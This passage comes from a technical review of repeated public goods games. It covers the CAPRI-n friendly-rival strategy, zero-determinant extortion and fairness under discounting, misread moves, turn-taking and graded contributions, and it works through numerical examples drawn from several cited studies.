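A memory of 2n − 1 rounds is long enough to cover the slowest recovery from n − 1 mistakes, in which each new mistake comes just as the group is about to return to cooperation. One mistake every second round takes up 2(n − 1) rounds, and players need one more round of memory to include the last round of full cooperation.

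The construction covers every group size, but Murase and Baek could verify it fully by computer only for two and three players. The calculation for four was too large, so they simulated the game. When each move had a one in 10,000 chance of error, groups of two, three and four CAPRI-n players cooperated fully in 99.9%, 99.7% and 97.8% of rounds. By the formula given earlier, Win-Stay Lose-Shift would achieve full cooperation in over 99.9% of rounds at all three sizes, so CAPRI-n gives up some cooperation for its defensibility.

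The loss could be much greater in larger groups. A group of CAPRI-n players leaves full defection with a probability of about nεⁿ⁻¹ per round, where ε is the chance of error. For seven players and an error rate of 1%, that is about once in 140 billion rounds. The group still cooperates most of the time if breakdowns are rarer than these recoveries, but the proof guarantees this only as ε approaches zero. Murase and Baek acknowledge that, at any fixed error rate, the strategy may stop being efficient above a certain group size.

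A long memory does not help players recover from mistakes unless they use it well. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, study a stricter relative of Win-Stay Lose-Shift, whose users contribute only if everyone has made the same move as everyone else in each of the last K rounds. If the whole group uses it, players contribute in a share of rounds equal to

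ε + (1 − 2ε)[(1 − ε)ⁿ + εⁿ]ᴷ

For seven players and an error rate of 1%, this is 92% with K = 1 (Win-Stay Lose-Shift) but 40% with K = 13, the number of rounds in CAPRI-7's memory. These players use their memory to delay forgiveness, whereas CAPRI-n players use theirs to work out who still owes a contribution.

### Evolutionary tests

Murase and Baek also tested whether CAPRI-n could compete successfully in a population whose members copy one another. They used a version of the public goods game in which each contribution benefits only the other players. In their simulations, CAPRI-n competed with every deterministic memory-one strategy in a population with a default size of 30.

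In groups of three, CAPRI-3 was far more common than any other strategy at all moderate population sizes and benefits from cooperation. Without it, defensible strategies such as always withholding did best when the population or the benefit was small, and cooperative strategies did best when either was large. In pairs, CAPRI-2 was common throughout, but Win-Stay Lose-Shift increasingly displaced it as the population or the benefit grew. CAPRI-2 beats Win-Stay Lose-Shift directly, but a third strategy that earns as much as CAPRI-2 can replace CAPRI-2 by chance, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift can then invade.

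In a second test, newcomers had the same memory length as CAPRI-n. A newcomer whose strategy is neither better nor worse than the existing one takes over a population of N players with probability 1/N. The test tried a billion random newcomers in the two-player game and five million in the three-player game, and none had a higher probability than this of taking over from CAPRI-n.

For pairs, this agrees with a proof that no strategy can do better against a friendly rival. Murase and Baek have no such proof for larger groups, and the random sample is weak evidence there because there are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ strategies of this length for three players, and a random one is unlikely to exploit CAPRI-3 well. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) found that evolution can lead to friendly rivals in a population divided into separate groups, but its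 players interacted in pairs.

These tests are less informative about how a lone CAPRI-n player would fare among players who don't copy one another. Against most random memory-one co-players in groups of three and four, CAPRI-n behaved much like a player who never contributes.

### What each approach requires

| | Cooperation-enforcing strategies | CAPRI-n |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication factor | Above n/2 | Any value between 1 and n |
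| Memory | One round | 2n − 1 rounds |
| After one mistaken refusal in a group of users | Grim players stop contributing; Win-Stay Lose-Shift players resume after one round | Users resume after one round of punishment |
| What one user guarantees | No co-player earns more than full cooperation pays | No co-player earns more than the user |
| Users needed to make collusion unprofitable | One | Everyone outside the colluding group |

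CAPRI-n players do not need to know r, because their rules depend only on who contributed, whereas ZD players generally have to calculate their probabilities from the payoffs. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek's earlier work on the two-player game, notes that a friendly rival can safely announce its strategy, since nobody can use the information to outscore it. Announcing it could also help recruit the other outsiders, whose participation is necessary when r is low.

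CAPRI-n players must keep a separate count for each person, while Grim and Win-Stay Lose-Shift players need only know whether everyone contributed or nobody did. Murase and Baek consider the counting manageable because players can ignore most details of the history. They cite an experiment in which people judged one another mainly by their last move and how often they had defected.

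## Discounting, errors, turn-taking and graded contributions, 2015 to 2026

The theorems about what one player or an alliance can enforce assume that the game never ends, everyone sees every move, all players move at once, and each contributes either the full amount or nothing. Since 2015, theorists have dropped these assumptions one at a time. In the public goods game, extortion remains possible under all four changes, with small losses, but exact fairness cannot be enforced if the game can end or players can misread one another.

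### Games that may end

Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, study groups whose game continues after each round with probability δ, the discount factor. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or five rounds if δ is 0.8. The same mathematics describes an endless game in which players care less about later rounds.

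In an endless game, a player's shifts in behaviour average out to zero (Akin's lemma), and the first move has no effect on the long-run payoffs. When later rounds carry less weight, the shifts no longer cancel completely, and what remains depends on the probability p₀ that the player contributes in the first round. A ZD player has to correct for this:

probability of contributing next = {a + φ[s·x + (1 − s)·l − y] − (1 − δ)p₀}/δ

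As before, a is 1 if the player has just contributed and 0 if not, x is the player's last payoff, and y is the co-players' average. Because of the correction, an extortioner must start by withholding. After a round in which nobody contributes, the extortioner's bracket is zero, so the formula gives a negative number unless p₀ is zero. The same reasoning, applied to a round in which everyone contributes, shows that a generous player must start by contributing.

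In the group of seven with r = 3 and c = 1, an extortioner with a slope of 5/6 has an extortion factor of 1.2. If the discount factor is 0.8 and φ is 21/19, then under the formula this extortioner withholds in the first round. In each later round, it contributes with a probability of 15/19 times the share of co-players who contributed in the previous round.

1. Suppose all six co-players always contribute. The extortioner contributes nothing in the first round and then contributes with probability 15/19 in each later round.
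2. The later rounds carry 80% of the total weight, so the extortioner's weighted rate of contribution is 0.8 × 15/19, or 12/19.
3. The extortioner averages 2.21 and each co-player 1.84, a ratio of 1.2.

This also shows where the limit on patience comes from. To keep the ratio at 1.2, the extortioner has to contribute 12/19 as much as the average co-player. But each reply comes a round late, so even an extortioner who matched every contribution would return only a fraction δ of them. The discount factor must therefore be at least 12/19, or about 0.63. Govaert and Cao's general threshold for the public goods game is

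δ ≥ [1 − (1 − s)(r − r/n)] / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − r/n)]

and it is the same for extortionate and generous strategies. In the group of seven, it gives these values:

| Extortion factor | Slope | Lowest discount factor | Average length of the game in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 11/18 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 5/6 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.79 | 4.7 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 50 |

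Harsh extortion needs less patience than mild extortion because a harsh extortioner gives back less. At the maximum extortion factor of 1.64, the player never contributes, and this strategy works even in a single round. Patience does not raise the maximum, which depends only on n and r. It also does not solve the co-players' free-rider problem, since the relation still ties only their average payoff to the extortioner's.

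Impatience does more damage to cooperation. Generous strategies form an equilibrium only if their slope is at least (n−2)/(n−1), and Govaert and Cao show that this requires

δ ≥ (n − r)(n − 1) / [(n − 1)² + r − 1]

At r = 3, generous play can be an equilibrium only if the game lasts an average of at least 2.7 rounds in a group of seven, 9 in a group of twenty and 49 in a group of a hundred. Grim, whose users stop contributing for good after one defection, is an equilibrium in the group of a hundred even if the game lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. Generous players need much longer games because they punish a free rider only slightly. Universal extortion can be an equilibrium at any discount factor if the slope is low enough.

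Fair strategies do not exist when δ is below 1. A player who uses proportional Tit-for-Tat and starts by contributing loses one contribution to co-players who never contribute, and cannot recover it. In practice the failure is small, because the player's expected total payoff differs from the co-players' average by at most one contribution, however long the game lasts.

Equalizers can start by contributing or withholding, but how they choose their first move affects the minimum discount factor they need. The group of seven has no equalizers at r = 3, but it does at r = 1.2. In that case, a player who wants to fix the co-players' average payoff at 0.1 needs a discount factor of at least 0.58 if they are certain to contribute, or certain to withhold, in the first round. If they decide their first move by a coin toss, they need only 0.17, because the first round then leaves less for later rounds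 to correct.

Govaert and Cao's other example is the snowdrift game, in which cooperators share the cost c of clearing a road, which gives everyone a benefit b. The group's total payoff is the same as long as at least one player cooperates. A generous player can therefore enforce any slope between 0 and 1 in a group of any size. An extortioner's slope must be at least 1 − c/[b(n−1)], which is 7/8 for five players with b = 2 and c = 1. At slopes that high, universal extortion is never an equilibrium, because a player surrounded by extortioners does better by clearing the road.

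### Misread contributions

Players may also misread what others did, whereas in Murase and Baek's work on friendly rivals, a player makes the wrong move and everyone sees it. In *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021) work out the consequences when two players each see only an unreliable signal of the other's move. A player's own payoff depends on that signal, so the payoff gives no further information about the other's move. In an ordinary public goods game, a player could calculate the number of contributors from the payoff, so misreading matters only if the returns are noisy too.

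One of their examples is equivalent to a two-player public goods game with c = 2 and r = 1.5. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. The last column applies to endless games.

| Chance of misreading a move | Payoffs an equalizer can fix | Lowest discount factor for an equalizer | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
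| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

At an error rate of one third, an equalizer can fix only a payoff of 0.5, and only in an endless game. Above that rate there are no equalizers.

With errors, fairness is again the first property that a player can no longer enforce. At a 10% error rate, a Tit-for-Tat player facing someone who always cooperates wrongly retaliates in a tenth of rounds and averages 1.05, against 0.85 for the co-player. Facing someone who always defects, the same player wrongly rewards a tenth of the defections and loses 0.05 per round, while the defector gains 0.15. The line through these two pairs of payoffs has a slope of 0.64, the steepest that any player can enforce at this error rate.

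Exact extortion fails for a related reason. An extortioner must never cooperate after mutual defection but must sometimes cooperate after the other player has cooperated. A player who sometimes mistakes defection for cooperation cannot do both, so the baseline payoff must be higher than the mutual-defection payoff. With a 10% error rate and a slope of 1/3, the baseline must lie between 0.19 and 0.81, which also rules out exact generosity.

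At the lowest of these baselines, an unconditional cooperator gets 0.51 instead of 0.40, and the would-be extortioner gets 1.16 instead of 1.20. The extortioner can also now earn less than the other player. This loss of protection is more serious in principle, though small here. Against an unconditional defector, the extortioner loses 0.04 while the defector earns 0.11.

Mamiya and colleagues analyze only two players, but the same reasoning works for larger groups in the public goods game. A ZD player's probability of contributing changes in equal steps with the number of contributing co-players, so misreading affects the player's average probability of contributing only by changing the average number of contributors the player sees. With 10% errors in the group of seven, a player whose six co-players all withhold sees 0.6 contributors on average.

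If η is the chance of misreading each co-player, the player has to react 1/(1 − 2η) times as strongly to what they see and subtract a constant to avoid rewarding imaginary contributions. With a baseline of zero, this would make some probabilities negative. To prevent that, the baseline must be at least

c · η/(1 − 2η) · [1/(1 − s) − r(n − 1)/n]

For a slope of 2/3 in the group of seven, this is only 0.05, compared with a payoff of 2 from full cooperation. At the lowest possible slope, 11/18, it is zero, because the player never contributes and so doesn't need to see anything. Proportional Tit-for-Tat is affected more. Its user earns 0.1 more than co-players who always contribute and 0.1 less than co-players who never do.

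### Taking turns

Taha, Mersal and Brikaa (2026), in *Strategic enforcement of linear payoff relations*, study a prisoner's dilemma in which three players move one at a time in a fixed order. Each cycle of three moves counts as one round, and a ZD player responds to the previous cycle. In their numerical example, every player receives a fixed payoff of 1 per cycle, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises each of the other two players' payoffs by 2. Apart from the fixed payoff, this is a public goods game with c = 3 and r = 2.

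Their extortioner cooperates with these probabilities:

| Co-players who cooperated in the last cycle | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

If both co-players always cooperate, the extortioner cooperates in 23% of cycles and averages 4.77, while each co-player averages 2.45. Their surpluses over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 are 3.77 and 1.45, which gives an extortion factor of 2.6. Taha and colleagues report it as 1.3 because they compare the extortioner's surplus with the sum of the two co-players' surpluses.

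They put the upper limit at 2 on their scale, or 4 on the scale of averages. The formula for simultaneous moves, (n−1)r/((n−1)r − n), also gives 4 when n = 3 and r = 2. One would expect the limits to match because Akin's lemma still holds if co-players see the extortioner's latest move before choosing.

Taha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that turn-taking changes ZD strategies significantly. They find that the player controls two columns in their determinant and argue that one of them allows equalizers without restriction but no extortion. The two columns differ only in sign, however, so they describe the same strategies. They also state that an equalizer can fix the co-players' average anywhere from 1 to 4, but in the numerical example their formulas give valid probabilities only for averages from 2 to 3, the same range as in the simultaneous game.

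Their emphasis on the player who moves first also seems misplaced for this example. Each act of cooperation has the same effect on payoffs whatever the others do, so average payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. A cycle can also begin with the second or third player's move, and either of them can enforce the same relations by responding to the last three moves.

### Contributions of any size

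People can choose how much to give to many public goods. In 2016, Alex McAvoy and Christoph Hauert extended ZD strategies to games with any range of actions and called the extended versions autocratic strategies. Ueda and colleagues restate McAvoy and Hauert's method in the study of Cournot oligopoly.

The player assigns a score to each of their possible actions. They then choose their next action at random, with probabilities set so that the expected change in score equals a chosen combination of the players' last payoffs. Because the scores are bounded, their average change tends to zero, and so does the average of the payoff combination. In the two-action game, the score is 1 for contributing and 0 for withholding.

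The autocratic player needs only two actions, even if everyone else can choose from a continuous range. Whatever the others do, one action must keep the combination of payoffs at or above zero, and the other must keep it at or below zero. The player switches between the two with suitable probabilities.

Allowing graded contributions does not change the limits on extortion in the public goods game. Payoffs change in proportion to each contribution, so the hardest cases for an extortioner are still those in which every co-player gives everything or nothing. The extortioner also has the most influence when choosing between these extremes. In the group of seven with r = 3, the maximum extortion factor remains 1.64 if everyone can contribute any amount from 0 to 1.

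By contrast, Ueda and colleagues prove that in the Cournot game of competing firms, a firm switching between two quantities can be fair but cannot be an equalizer or an extortioner. Their proof covers only strategies that use two quantities, but they expect the same result for strategies that use more.

Equalizers fail because rivals who produce nothing earn zero whatever the firm does, so the firm cannot fix their average profit at any other value. It cannot fix the average at zero either, because rivals who produce enough to push the price to zero make a loss that nobody else can offset.

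Flooding also makes extortion impossible. In Ueda and colleagues' example, each unit costs 1 to produce and a firm can make at most 2.5 units. If the price is zero and every rival produces 2.5 units, each rival loses 2.5. An extortioner with a baseline of zero and a factor of 3 would have to lose three times as much, 7.5, but can lose only 2.5. In the public goods game, players cannot impose unlimited losses on themselves and others in this way. If two firms can choose only between the equilibrium quantity and a smaller, collusive one, the Cournot game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and extortion is possible again.

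Unlike any public goods player, a firm can also fix its own average profit, though only at zero or at a loss. It does this by switching between producing nothing and flooding the market.

Ueda and colleagues also simulated a fair firm facing rivals that gradually changed their behaviour when a change raised their immediate profit. With one such rival, the rival settled on the collusive quantity, which the study interprets as evidence that the fair strategy promotes collusion. The numbers suggest otherwise:

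- The fair firm normally produces 1/2 a unit, and the rival's most profitable reply to that is 1/4, the collusive quantity. The rival would choose it even if the fair firm never responded to anything.
- Both firms earn 0.054 per round, less than half of the 0.111 that each would earn in the ordinary one-shot equilibrium.
- In a normal round they produce 3/4 of a unit between them, more than the 2/3 in that equilibrium, so customers pay less.

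When there were two adapting rivals, they chose the smaller quantity only after the fair firm had flooded the market. Each earned 0.040 per round, compared with the 0.050 they would have earned if both had always chosen the smaller quantity. The fair firm controlled only their average payoff, so each rival could gain by letting the other produce less, just as outsiders can gain from others' contributions in the public goods game.

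### Longer memories and other constraints

Almost all of this theory concerns players who remember one round. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, found that a longer memory does not let a player enforce more payoff relations in two-player games that may end and have any finite number of actions. A simple rule can enforce any payoff relation that a more complex strategy can.

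That rule, a two-point reactive learning strategy, depends on the opponent's last action and on the probabilities with which the player chose their own last action. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.7 and happens to defect. A memory-one player responds to their own defection, whereas a reactive learner adjusts the 0.7. The rule needs only two fixed responses to mix between.

When the constraint separates into one part for each player's action, an even simpler rule is enough, based only on the opponent's last action. The extortioner in the earlier example of a group of seven uses a similar rule, responding only to the share of co-players who contributed.

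Dimou and McAvoy give an exact formula for the lowest discount factor at which a relation becomes enforceable, and show that linear programming can find it efficiently. They also explain why fairness is so sensitive to the length of the game. Depending on the game, a player can enforce a symmetric relation such as equal payoffs either at every length, including a single round, or only if play is endless. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can enforce equal payoffs only if play is endless.

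Their theory also covers constraints that are not linear in the payoffs. A player can attach any number to each combination of moves and make the expected total zero. This may confine the two players' payoffs to a region instead of a line, so the player guarantees an inequality between them.

These theorems do not extend to groups. In the public goods game, however, the limit on a single player's extortion factor holds whatever the extortioner does, so a longer memory cannot raise it.

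### Averages that never settle

The theory usually assumes that long-run average payoffs exist, but an opponent can prevent this. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives the example of a player who alternates between periods of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the one before. The share of rounds in which this player has cooperated keeps swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4. Against a Tit-for-Tat player, neither side's average payoff converges, so a claim that the two long-run averages are equal has no clear meaning.

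Ueda proves a result that avoids the problem for any number of players and any finite set of actions. If the expected value of the payoff combination that a ZD player controls is summed over the rounds, the total stays within a fixed bound, however long the game lasts. The average per round therefore tends to zero, even if the individual payoffs never settle.

For an equalizer with a target of 2 points per round in the conventional prisoner's dilemma, the bound is 3 points, so the opponent's expected total after a thousand rounds must be between 1,997 and 2,003. Ueda checked this case by averaging a million simulated games against an opponent who moved at random, and the average totals stayed within the bound.

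In the public goods game, the bound on the running total is 1/φ. This is the earlier error bound for games of limited length, expressed as a total instead of an average, and the proof from Akin's lemma already contains it. Ueda adds that the bound describes what ZD players achieve better than the limit does.

### Alliances without the original assumptions

Of these extensions, only the Cournot study covers alliances, and it covers only fair ones. The others consider control by a single player. But the argument for strategy alliances requires only that each ally's own payoff relation holds exactly, so adding up the relations works equally well in games that may end.

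The four allies in the group of seven who each use a slope of 5/8 together have an extortion factor of 4. By Govaert and Cao's formula, each ally's relation requires a discount factor of only 1/22, so the allies can keep the ratio at four to one even if the game has a 95% chance of ending after every round. They start by withholding and contribute very little afterwards, so they have little to make up for later.

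Misreading raises the baseline of each ally's relation, and the alliance's relation has the same higher baseline. It also makes coordination harder for a synchronized alliance, whose members must agree on what they saw before choosing a joint move. When players take turns, allies cannot move simultaneously, but those who move later in a cycle can copy the first ally's move. Even where averages never settle, the four allies can keep their running total within a fixed bound, though it is twice as wide as a single player's.
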